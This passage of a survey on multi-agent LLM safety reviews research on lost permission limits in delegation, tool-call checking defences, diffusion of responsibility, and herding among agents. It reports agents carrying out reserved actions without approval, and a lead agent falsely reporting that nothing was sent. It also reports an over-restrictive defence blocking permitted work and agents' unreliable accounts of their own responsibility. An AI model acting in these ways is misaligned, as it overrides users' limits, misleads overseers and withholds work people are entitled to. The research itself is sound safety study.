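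A run from the healthcare tasks shows how losing a limit during delegation can lead to a violation. A school had requested a child's immunisation record, and the user wanted a nurse to review the packet before anything left the clinic. The lead agent passed this limit on correctly to two team supervisors. The first supervisor sent its two workers empty messages, and both workers sent the record to the school. The second supervisor's side of the team stopped at the draft and asked the user. At the end, the lead agent reported that nobody had sent anything.

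Such cases cannot explain most of the violations. In three-level hierarchies, the rates were:

| Team | Reserved action carried out | Limit lost in a handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 33.5% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| Sol lead, Nano elsewhere | 39.5% | 67.5% |

Even if every recorded loss in the Qwen teams had led to a violation, about 32 of the 33.5 points would still have come from runs where the judge found the limit intact.

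The judge found 83% of the losses in 132 runs that people had labelled. Correcting for the losses it missed would raise Qwen's loss rate only from 1.3% to about 1.6%. Missed losses could explain all of Qwen's violations only if the judge had missed around 96% of them.

The Qwen figures have a more serious problem. Xu and colleagues' breakdown by handoff includes 733 losses for Qwen across all team arrangements, but their rates imply only about 55. If the larger number is right, lost limits could explain many more of Qwen's violations. For Gemini and Nano, however, the two sets of figures agree closely and violations still far exceed losses, so at least some agents must have overstepped a limit that had reached them.

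Several explanations are plausible. A worker may treat its supervisor's order as permission, even when the same message contains the limit. A supervisor can also call tools while it combines the workers' reports. The lead has read the user's request itself, so it can violate a limit even when no text has been lost. Xu and colleagues cite OpenAI's description of Sol as too eager to finish and inclined to treat an action as allowed unless the instructions clearly forbid it. The published rates do not distinguish between these explanations.

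Losing a limit often did no harm. Teams made up entirely of Sol lost the limit in 44.7% of runs but carried out reserved actions in only 0.6%. In peer networks, agents never acted on at least 94% of the losses.

When Sol led Nano workers, the team took reserved actions more often than a team made up of either model alone. Averaged over the four hierarchies, the rates were 24.9% of tasks for the mixed team, 9.4% for all Nano, and 1.0% for all Sol. According to Xu and colleagues, this happens because Sol tends to drop the limit when it restates a task, and Nano, unlike Sol, then takes the reserved action. But when the same mix of models worked as peers, they took reserved actions in only 0.2% of tasks, even though the limit was lost in 43%, so a less careful worker and a lost limit are not enough on their own to produce a high rate.

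The figure for all-Sol teams is less certain than the others. Xu and colleagues report 600 tasks per arrangement, but their token totals and loss counts fit only 200, in which case the 1.0% is eight violations in 800 runs. The gap between 1.0% and 24.9% is still far too large to be due to chance. It matters in practice because using an expensive model to direct cheap ones is an obvious way to save money, and a company that had tested Sol alone would not expect the gap.

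### Two defences for the payments batch

Better handoffs would help with lost limits but not with ignored ones. Xu and colleagues therefore tested two defences that check each tool call before it takes effect. Both start with a separate model that reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes one rule for each tool. A rule has a scope, which is what the agents may use the tool for, and a stage, which is when they may use it. For the payments task, the rules include:

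| Tool | Scope | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the batch | Validated payments, for the user's review | Now |
| Pay vendors | Payments in the prepared batch | After approval |
| Search the policy manual | Outside the task | Never |

When an agent makes a call, the check gives the scope a score of 0 if the call fits, 1 if this is unclear and 2 if it does not fit. It scores the stage 0 for "now", 1 for "after approval" and 2 for "never". The verdict is the higher of the two scores:

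verdict = max(scope, stage)

A verdict of 0 allows the call, 1 requires the user to confirm it, and 2 blocks it. Drafting the batch scores max(0, 0) = 0, so it goes ahead. Paying the batch scores max(0, 1) = 1, so the manager has to confirm. Paying a supplier who is not in the batch scores max(2, 1) = 2, so the call is blocked.

The first defence, which Xu and colleagues call Source, keeps these rules outside the team and checks every call against them. Even if the orchestrator tells the payments agent that approval is a formality, the manager still has to confirm the payment, because that message isn't an input to the check.

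The second defence, Chain, sends a copy of the rules with each handoff. A model proposes extra restrictions to suit the subtask, and ordinary code ensures that the new rules are never looser than the old ones. Suppose a larger version of the pipeline has a supervisor for payments. The orchestrator first asks the supervisor to check the bills, and the model sets the drafting tool's permission to "never" because checking bills does not require a draft. When the supervisor then asks a worker to draft the batch, the code blocks the request, and no agent further down the chain can restore the permission. No payment is made without approval, but the manager never receives the batch.

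Xu and colleagues found that this kind of over-restriction was common. The table gives results for all the team arrangements together, with reserved actions first and completed tasks second:

| Team | No defence | Source | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% / 94.0% | 5.1% / 94.7% | 0.0% / 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% / 94.9% | 3.1% / 93.0% | 0.0% / 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% / 90.1% | 2.0% / 91.2% | 0.0% / 85.1% |
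| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% / 84.5% | 5.2% / 80.4% | 0.2% / 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% / 94.7% | 0.4% / 93.5% | 0.0% / 86.7% |
| Sol lead, Nano elsewhere | 12.5% / 94.2% | 2.0% / 89.7% | 0.0% / 57.9% |

Chain almost eliminated reserved actions, as expected from the theorem, but it lowered completion by 5.0 to 36.3 points. In the Qwen teams, it blocked more than half of the calls the task required. Source never lowered completion by more than 4.5 points and used fewer extra tokens.

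Source looks less effective in the table than it would be with an attentive user. The test had no real user, so the software automatically approved every confirmation the check requested, and most of the remaining reserved actions followed such an approval. When Xu and colleagues rescored the same runs with every confirmation refused, reserved actions fell to 0.1% or less. Completion fell by about one point or less for most teams and by 5.8 points for Sol. In the payments company, the result would depend on whether the manager reads the requests before approving them.

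The poor completion rates under Chain don't show that narrowing fails in general, because the model that proposed the restrictions was given the subtask but not the user's original request, and had to predict what later agents would need. A company could instead fix each agent's permissions in advance, or let an agent that lacks a permission ask the user for it. Wei and Xiong's model allows for the second option, since a plan that does not fit the existing grant can lead to a request for more authority. MasDrift tested neither approach.

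Source takes its rules only from the user's request and the list of tools. It works well for the approval rule if the user states that rule. But it cannot enforce the monthly limit or detect a supplier's change of owner, because both depend on facts that are not in the request.

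## Who is responsible for what the whole system does

Permission limits can stop an agent from paying suppliers too early, but an agent must also be assigned to notice when a supplier has a new owner or the month's payments have passed 50,000 dollars. When each agent looks after only its own part, no one may be responsible for checking the whole, and it can be hard to say afterwards who should answer for a broken rule.

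### Three senses of "responsible"

Suppose the orchestrator tells the payments agent that the manager's approval is a formality, and the payments agent releases the money. "Who was responsible?" can then mean:

- **Role:** whose job was it to check for the approval? This depends on the instructions the company wrote, and the answer may be that no agent had the job.
- **Causal share:** whose actions made a difference to the outcome? Both agents' did, since either could have stopped the payment.
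- **Liability:** who has to answer for it in law, for example by paying a fine or compensation? An agent owns nothing and cannot be sued, so the answer is a person or an organisation.

The party that causes a violation, the party at fault and the party legally liable can all be different. An agent may cause a violation that it had no instructions to look for, and a company may be liable when none of its employees did anything wrong.

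When several agents contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say how much each one caused. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses fishermen who could have kept their fishery going only by acting together. Viewed as a single agent, the group is almost fully to blame, but the paper leaves open how much of that blame each member bears. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) proposes dividing it by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Each agent's share is the amount by which the group's blame rises when that agent joins, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time.

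In a simplified version, v(S) is 1 if anyone in S could have stopped the payment and 0 otherwise. Whichever of the orchestrator and the payments agent joins first raises v from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each of them therefore gets a share of one half, and the records agent, which could not have stopped the payment, gets zero. The split is equal even though the orchestrator misdescribed the approval rule, so a causal share is a poor substitute for a judgement about who failed in a duty. In the 2019 paper, blameworthiness is only one component of moral responsibility.

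### Bystanders and vetoes

Diffusion of responsibility is an idea from social psychology. A newspaper had reported, wrongly as it later turned out, that 38 people witnessed a murder in New York without helping. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses could explain such inaction better than indifference. They put each student alone in a room to talk with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one of the supposed students seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed that only they could hear it, 85% reported it before the victim's voice cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

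Many of those who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané suggest that each witness feels less responsible, expects less blame, and can assume that somebody else is already helping.

A group can still help even if each member is less likely to. If each of *n* witnesses helps with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is

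1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

With the figures above, the formula gives an 85% chance of help with one witness, 86% with two and 84% with five. Four extra witnesses had made help no more likely by the time the victim's voice cut off, and they made it less likely in the first minute. Agents running the same model probably do worse than the formula predicts, since they may share blind spots. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell more steeply in groups of models from one family than in mixed groups. It also reports that reversing the order of the agents could recover up to 24 percentage points of accuracy, which suggests that agents were deferring to whichever came first as well as relying on others to act.

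In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) use the same term for a property of the decision procedure. In their model, agents act in turn, and each knows what the others have already done. An agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused if two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome.

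If the orchestrator can hold a batch or order its payment, and the payments agent can then hold it or pay, the possible outcomes are:

| What happens | Could the orchestrator have ensured the opposite? | Could the payments agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator holds the batch | No | No |
| The orchestrator orders payment, but the payments agent holds the batch | No | Yes |
| The orchestrator orders payment, and the payments agent pays | Yes | Yes |

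When the money goes out, responsibility is diffused because each agent could have stopped the payment. Naumov and Tao prove that two agents acting in turn can avoid this diffusion only if one of them is a "dictator", meaning it can bring about any of the outcomes regardless of what the other does. With more agents, avoiding diffusion requires the procedure to give the whole decision to a single agent at some point. The theorem does not cover agents that act simultaneously, as in a majority vote by paper ballot, which has neither diffusion nor a dictator.

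The theorem does not justify putting one agent in charge of payments. A company that requires two signatures wants either signer to be able to stop a payment, and whenever both sign, responsibility is diffused in Naumov and Tao's sense. Removing one signature would make it easier to assign blame but would also remove a safeguard.

Diffusion of responsibility in Darley and Latané's sense occurs when an agent fails to act on a problem in a group that it would have acted on alone. Two signers can share the power to stop a payment without this happening, if each checks every payment as carefully as they would alone. Conversely, a payments agent may be the only one able to stop a payment and still let it through because it assumes that the orchestrator has checked it.

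### One manager and eight coders

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether the behavioural kind of diffusion explains why teams of agents do worse than single agents on safety. They ran five Claude models on the software and consultancy tasks from the earlier gap study. In the software tasks, a project manager split the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. All the agents could run programs in a shared folder, but only the coders could change files. In the basic design, they could not message one another.

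The safety score was the share of sepsis patients that the finished program treated, or the share of its recommended articles that were not misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each design about 30 times per model. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored than single agents:

| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
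| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on the recommender. A company could not have predicted either result from the other, or from testing the model alone.

A small gap can also occur because the single agent does badly. With the best team design, Sonnet 4.6 scored about 18 points higher on sepsis than a single Sonnet agent. Since no score can exceed 100%, the single agent must have missed at least about 18% of sepsis patients on average. Its team's one-point gap is therefore weak evidence of whether either program was fit for use.

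In the consultancy tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single consultant with a flat team of eleven agents and a hierarchy of twelve. Some prompts were neutral, and others told agents to put business first. Opus 4.1 teams scored clearly lower on ethics than the single consultant under both kinds of prompt. Opus 4.7 teams did so in some conditions, and the gaps for the other models were smaller.

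Some of these comparisons rest on incomplete data. Under the business-first prompts, 81 of the 150 single-agent runs with Opus 4.7 had no score, mostly because calls to the AI judge failed. When Srinivasan and colleagues used only the four scenarios with complete data, the gap shrank from 0.81 to 0.68 points on a seven-point scale for the flat team, and from 0.95 to 0.51 for the hierarchy. They also excluded runs that produced no proposal, which removed up to 124 of 150 runs in one condition. If many of those were refusals by single agents, the comparison leaves out some of the single agents' most cautious behaviour.

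### Testing, discovering and fixing

A team can fail to protect patients at several stages. The coders may each test their own module without running the whole program on real data. If they do run it, they may not notice that it discharges patients with sepsis. An agent that notices may leave the problem alone because it is in another agent's module.

Srinivasan and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent in a run tested the whole program (T), discovered harm to patients (D) or tried to fix it (F). It also recorded whether agents passed responsibility to others or argued that the harm did not need fixing. Sonnet had to support each finding with a quotation from the transcript. It had the final score before it started reading, so it may have been more likely to find fault with bad runs.

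With Mythos Preview, teams tested the whole program less often than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it after discovering it. A run counted as tested if any agent did the test, which should have favoured the teams because they had nine agents that could do it.

To estimate how much of the safety gap these behaviours explain, Srinivasan and colleagues used a mediation analysis. They began with a regression that predicts each run's safety score from its model and team design, and then added the three behaviours one after another:

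safety score = model + design + t·T + d·D + f·F

Here T, D and F are each 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not, and t, d and f are the differences in score that go with them. If teams score lower because they test, discover and fix less, the effect of the design should shrink as the behaviours enter the equation. Averaged over the five models, the single agent's lead in percentage points changed as follows:

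| Included in the regression | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Model and design only | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Testing added | 18.4 | 11.3 |
| Discovery added | 16.8 | 11.3 |
| Attempted fixes added | 3.9 | 10.4 |

On sepsis, the lead fell from 24.1 points to 3.9, so the three behaviours accounted for 84% of it. The largest drop came with attempted fixes. A team and a single agent that tested, found problems and fixed them equally often would probably score about the same.

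On the recommender, the behaviours accounted for only 16% of the lead, which was not statistically significant. Agents in ordinary teams discovered harm in about 7% of recommender runs, compared with 27% of sepsis runs, and Mythos Preview teams never did. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that diffusion of responsibility "substantially" accounts for the safety gap, but this fits the sepsis task much better than the recommender.

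Even the 84% does not measure a causal effect. The researchers assigned the team designs at random, so a difference between designs is an effect of the design, but they did not assign which runs would include a test or a fix. Agents that try to fix harm may also be more careful in other ways, and the regression's estimate for fixes would include the effects of that care. A stronger test would make some teams run the whole program and leave everything else unchanged.

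### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried code review by dedicated reviewers, by fellow coders and by the manager, and repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap on either software task. One likely reason is that each reviewer judged one module at a time and could ask for changes but was not in charge of the finished program.

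On sepsis, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system also failed to close the gap. This resembles the seizure experiment, where each person was less likely to act when everyone shared the duty. The gap also remained when coders reported concerns to the manager, who could decide what to do but could not change the files.

The remedies that did better are in the next table, which gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

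| Change | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent in place of the team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The group chat's effect varied widely between models, which the average does not show. On sepsis, the chat raised the score of Mythos Preview teams by 54 points and lowered that of Opus 4.6 teams by 3. A chat lets an agent raise a problem, but whether one does so and another then fixes it still depends on the model.

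The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed it to change any file, whoever had written it. On sepsis, teams with a lead tested, discovered and fixed more, and these behaviours accounted for 76% of their gain. Opus 4.1 teams gained nothing from having a lead on either task.

The written specification seems to work differently. Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote down what safety required of the whole system and gave every coder a copy. Teams with the document did not test or discover more often, and the three behaviours explained only 6% of its effect on sepsis. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made coders more cautious within their own modules. This could explain why combining it with a lead worked best, since a lead can catch problems that cautious coders leave behind.

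With every model, the combination raised sepsis teams to the level of single agents, both on average and in the worst tenth of runs. The researchers also compared it with single agents whose prompts stressed their responsibility for safety, to check that its effect didn't come only from mentioning safety. The combination was less effective on the recommender, where Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below a single agent. In the consultancy, an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised Opus 4.1's ethics scores above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised them further.

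All of this evidence comes from Claude models. The targets of the software tasks conflict, so a team can raise its safety score by accepting a lower business score, and 31% of the sepsis runs in the mediation analysis had a perfect safety score. The lead did extra testing, which suggests that it made teams more attentive, but part of the gain may come from trading business performance for safety. The experiments do not show how well a lead would enforce a rule that agents can always follow, such as getting the manager's approval.

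There is also a reason for agents to keep to their own tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and that an agent can do harm by acting on its own initiative outside its task. The reserved actions in MasDrift were harm of that kind. A safety lead that could edit every file might be acceptable in a coding team, but in the payments pipeline it could change bank details and release money, which would break the separation of duties. The company could instead give the lead access to the whole record and let it hold any payment but not make one. None of these experiments tested that narrower role, but it fits the principle that delegation should not add permissions.

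### Duties under the EU AI Act

None of these roles is a legal one. The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to organisations and people, mainly according to whether they are providers or deployers. Broadly, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Contracts and other law, rather than the Act itself, determine who must compensate a person the system harms.

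The EU AI Act does not mention AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that lawmakers defined AI systems by what the systems do so that they would not have to keep updating the definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models apply to agents too, but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. It does not settle whether a pipeline of four agents is one AI system or four.

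This may matter little for a company that builds its own payments pipeline, because the company would probably be both provider and deployer of the whole pipeline. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide from an industry foundation, warns that compliance by the underlying model's developer does not cover such a company's duties. If the company bought a finished pipeline instead, the seller would normally be the provider and the company the deployer.

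A deployer can also become a provider by putting its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifying such a system, or repurposing a system for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Companies often change pipelines by adding an agent or rewriting a prompt, and it may be hard to say when such changes become substantial.

Responsibility is harder to trace when agents belong to different organisations. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren distinguishes systems in which one provider controls all the agents from those in which agents interact across organisations, and focuses on the second kind. If the company bought its screening agent from a vendor and a missed sanctions match led to an unlawful payment, the cause might be the vendor's search, the company's handoff or both.

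The EU changed the Act's timetable in 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amending regulation appeared on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
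| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Accounts from before the amendment, including that of Kaptein and colleagues, give August 2026 as the start for high-risk systems.

Paying suppliers does not resemble any of the high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, so the payments pipeline would probably fall outside the rules for those uses. The Act therefore gives the payments company few specific duties about approvals or spending limits, even though a mistake could be expensive. Sanctions law, contracts and the company's own policies matter more there. A hospital's sepsis program would probably count as a medical device, in which case the 2028 date would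 apply.

The transparency duties are broader. *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that an agent able to interact with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. This also applies in multi-agent systems. If the screening agent emailed a supplier about the supplier's new owner, it would have to say that it is artificial and name the company, even though its instructions came from the orchestrator.

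### Official guidance on who does what

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), goes into more detail about how to divide responsibilities within a company. It sets out good practice for organisations that use agents, starting from the principle that these organisations and the people who oversee the agents remain accountable for what the agents do. It warns that involving many parties, from model developers to end users, can diffuse accountability, and advises companies to specify in their contracts who must provide security, data protection and performance guarantees.

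One of its examples has almost the same shape as the payments pipeline. At the accounting firm PwC Singapore, three agents work mostly in sequence to draft sections of internal reports. People hold the following responsibilities:

- The owner of the use case confirms that it is appropriate, and remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight.
- A technology risk team advises on security, access and compliance.
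- The development team designs the agents and their safeguards, and monitors changes to the models.
- The people who use the drafts check and approve them.

PwC assigned these responsibilities by human function rather than by agent, so they would still make sense if it replaced three agents with five. The use-case owner also has a duty that covers the whole system, much like the safety lead in the experiments. But the example includes no evidence of how often this arrangement catches mistakes. Mistakes in report drafting are also less likely to cause harm, since a person reads every draft before anyone relies on it.

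IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity and linking it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. It notes that current identity systems work poorly when agents start subagents. Linking an agent to a supervising agent helps a company trace its actions, but the company still has to link that supervisor to a person or department. If a payments agent is linked to an orchestrator, and the orchestrator isn't linked to anyone, the company can trace a payment order to the orchestrator but hasn't established who is responsible for it.

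### Can a responsible agent replace a responsible person?

An agent can take over some of what a responsible person does. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, agents acting as safety leads fixed problems in other agents' work and ran tests that others had skipped. An agent can also check every payment, which a busy manager may not have time to do.

An agent acting as safety lead cannot take over the company's liability. A fine would not deter it, and the company could replace the model behind it the next day. If naming an agent were enough to satisfy the law, a company could choose a weak one, blame it for each failure and have little reason to improve the pipeline. Leaving the liability with the company gives it a reason to choose the safety lead carefully and check that the agent works.

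Asking agents to explain their own responsibility is a weak check. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that how agents attributed responsibility was largely unrelated to how they had compromised with a partner, and it advises against relying on their reports for oversight. Students in Darley and Latané's experiment were similarly unreliable, saying that the other listeners had not affected them although the results showed otherwise. A safety lead's statement that it has checked everything therefore needs to be backed by a record of the checks.

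Naming a responsible person is not enough either. Kaptein and colleagues note that a reviewer under time pressure, facing "a wall of context", may only rubber-stamp the request. The agents may also have broken a rule before they ask for approval, and a large group of them can produce more requests than people can read. IMDA adds that people trust a system too much when it has been reliable in the past. It suggests auditing the approvals, for example by monitoring how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule the agents. A manager who approves every batch within seconds may share the blame but is probably not exercising much control.

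The safety lead was useful in the experiments because it could see the whole program and change it. The manager in the payments company similarly needs the invoices, the sanctions results, each supplier's total for the month and any changes of ownership, along with enough time to read them and the power to refuse payment. A lead agent could assemble these records and hold the batch while anything is missing, but the manager would still have to decide whether to pay.

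## Behaviour that arises from interaction between agents

Agents in the payments pipeline can influence one another's judgments even if every handoff is complete, no agent has more authority than the company granted, and somebody is in charge of the whole batch. Because the agents read one another's conclusions, a reviewer may judge an invoice differently after learning that two others have passed it. Researchers call a pattern emergent when it appears in a group but not in its members alone. They can test for one by running the same agents separately on the same inputs, without the others' messages, and checking whether the pattern disappears.

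Testing each agent by itself may also fail to reveal a lost fact, a widened permission or an unowned task. Repairing the pipeline helps to distinguish these faults from behaviour that arises from interaction. If the company paid the wrong firm because a handoff left out the supplier's new owner, restoring that note should solve the problem. If an agent had too much authority, narrowing it should solve the problem, and if nobody checked for the manager's approval, giving one agent that job should. A pattern that persists after all these repairs probably comes from the agents' influence on one another.

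*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines emergent systemic risk more narrowly, as risk that cannot be observed in tests of single models, arises from the structure and dynamics of the interaction, and makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. The first condition is too strict if it covers every possible test of a single model. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) predicted how far posts would spread among 1,000 agents by questioning one agent at a time. They told a small open model how many of its contacts had shared a post, asked whether it would share the post too, and repeated each question 200 times. The predictions closely matched full simulations. Tests of a single agent can therefore predict emergent behaviour if they describe what the other agents have done.

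### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

| Failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to act together | Two payments agents each leave an urgent invoice for the other |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | Two departments' purchasing agents use up a shared budget on things neither needs most |
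| Collusion | Agents cooperate when they should compete | Rival suppliers' pricing agents keep their bids high |

One of their experiments shows that agents can fail to coordinate when they follow different rules, even if either rule would work if all of them followed it. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for copies without this training.

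Agents in one company's pipeline usually share a goal, so most of their failures would count as miscoordination, including cases where they all agree on the wrong answer. Hammond and colleagues treat the mechanisms behind such failures separately, as risk factors. One risk factor is network effects, in which a small change to the agents or their connections greatly changes the group's behaviour.

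### The order in which agents speak

When agents work in sequence, later ones read what earlier ones wrote, so their order can change the result. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, tested this with 5,760 invented loan applications. A regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, all running the same model, considered each application in turn, and the last of them made the decision. Only the order changed:

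| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

With Llama 70B, at least 1,250 applications received different decisions under the strictest ordering and the most generous one. The lending rules had not changed, and an auditor who read the four prompts would find nothing to explain the difference.

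Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. Bajaj and colleagues infer that the first agent influences how the others see the case. Changing the order also changes who makes the final decision, but this cannot easily explain the pattern, because the risk manager did not make the final decision when approvals were lowest. The exact figures are less certain, because the paper's main text gives narrower ranges than the appendix, which is the source of the table.

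### How an early error becomes unanimous

In an information cascade, agents stop relying on their own evidence because earlier agents' verdicts seem more informative. Suppose three agents judge in turn whether an invoice is genuine or a duplicate, with both equally likely at the start. Each agent has one piece of evidence, which is right two times in three. (*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, a 2025 paper, gave models a diagnosis task with the same odds.) The invoice is in fact a duplicate.

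1. The first agent's evidence is misleading, and it calls the invoice genuine.
2. The second agent's evidence points to a duplicate, but it trusts the earlier verdict more and calls the invoice genuine.
3. The third agent's evidence also points to a duplicate, but it sees two verdicts the other way and calls the invoice genuine.

All the agents reach the wrong verdict, although two of the three pieces of evidence pointed to the right one. If the agents had judged separately, a majority would have caught the duplicate.

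The second agent overrated the first verdict, which rested on evidence no better than its own. Agents that weigh verdicts correctly can also start a cascade. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) calculates the probabilities for agents that break ties by following their own evidence. Such an agent uses its evidence as long as neither side leads by more than one earlier verdict. Once one side leads by two, the next agent does better to ignore its own evidence, and so does every agent after it.

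For three agents, the chances are:

| How agents treat earlier verdicts | Majority is wrong | All three are wrong | A unanimous verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't see them | 26% | 4% | 11% |
| They weigh each one equally with their own evidence | 26% | 11% | 20% |
| They trust them over their own evidence | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In the first row, all three agents are wrong only if all three pieces of evidence mislead, which has a probability of (1/3)³, or about 4%. In the second row, it is enough for the first two pieces to mislead, which has a probability of (1/3)², or about 11%. In the third row, one misleading piece is enough.

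If each agent gives each earlier verdict the same weight as its own evidence, the majority is right as often as if the agents had judged separately, but a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence. If the later agents instead trust the first verdict over their own evidence, three approvals amount to one check, and adding more agents that do the same doesn't change this. A manager who sees the three approvals might still think that three checks have been done.

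### Herding and peer pressure in experiments

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested for cascades in a way that closely fits the definition of emergence. They adapted a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how many times others had downloaded each one. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents picked four songs from a list of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend, without knowing what the others had chosen. Another sixteen groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far. Half of these groups saw the songs in random order, and half saw them ranked by popularity.

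Without the counts, random halves of the same population recommended almost the same songs, but groups running the same model ended up with different favourites when they had the counts. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in the ranked condition predicted a song's later popularity better than the model's independent preferences did.

Hashemi and colleagues also measured how far each group's recommendations moved from those made independently. When the lists were ranked, agents moved on average about four times as far as people did, and when the lists were unranked, about nine times as far. The comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs and the agents only read lyrics. The experiment shows that a running count of other agents' approvals can change what agents approve. It does not show that the groups made more mistakes, because there is no right answer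 about which song to recommend.

Discussion between agents can also hide dissent. In *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025), six agents discussed moral statements for four rounds and rated each from 1 to 7. Most discussions ended with all six agents giving the same rating, so the last round alone would not show that any agent had disagreed earlier.

When all six agents ran Claude 3.5 Haiku, an AI judge classified 62.8% of the relevant responses as attributing the agents' convergence to peer pressure. For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the figure was 0.2%. These rates cover only stated reasons, and an agent can follow the group while giving another reason. The researchers had also chosen a prompt that led most groups to agree, so the amount of convergence partly reflects that choice. The difference between the models is harder to explain by the prompt, since they all had the same one.

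In the payments pipeline, a records agent might report that an invoice looks like a duplicate, then withdraw the objection after two other agents call the invoice genuine. The handoff to the payments agent would accurately record that all three agree. The objection would disappear because the records agent changed its verdict, not because a fact was lost between agents.

### Moral judgement in groups

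*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* found that models became more accepting of direct harm, such as pushing one person to save five, after six rounds of group discussion. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Acceptance of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves many, did not change significantly.

Models also differed in how much they shifted. The same odds rose about fivefold for Gemma 3 and 1.8-fold for GPT-4.1, whose shift was significant only in groups of three. The reasons for the shift are unclear. According to the text, groups gave more equal weight to everyone's welfare, but the estimates for five of the six models have the opposite sign. The comparison also doesn't show whether a single agent would shift the same way after thinking about a dilemma for six rounds.

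*MAEBE* has a better control in one respect. Erisken and colleagues told single agents that they belonged to a group and gave them the same prompt as the real groups, so the main difference was the discussion. For most models, the single agents' ratings did not reliably predict the groups' ratings, and groups tended to move towards the ends of the scale.

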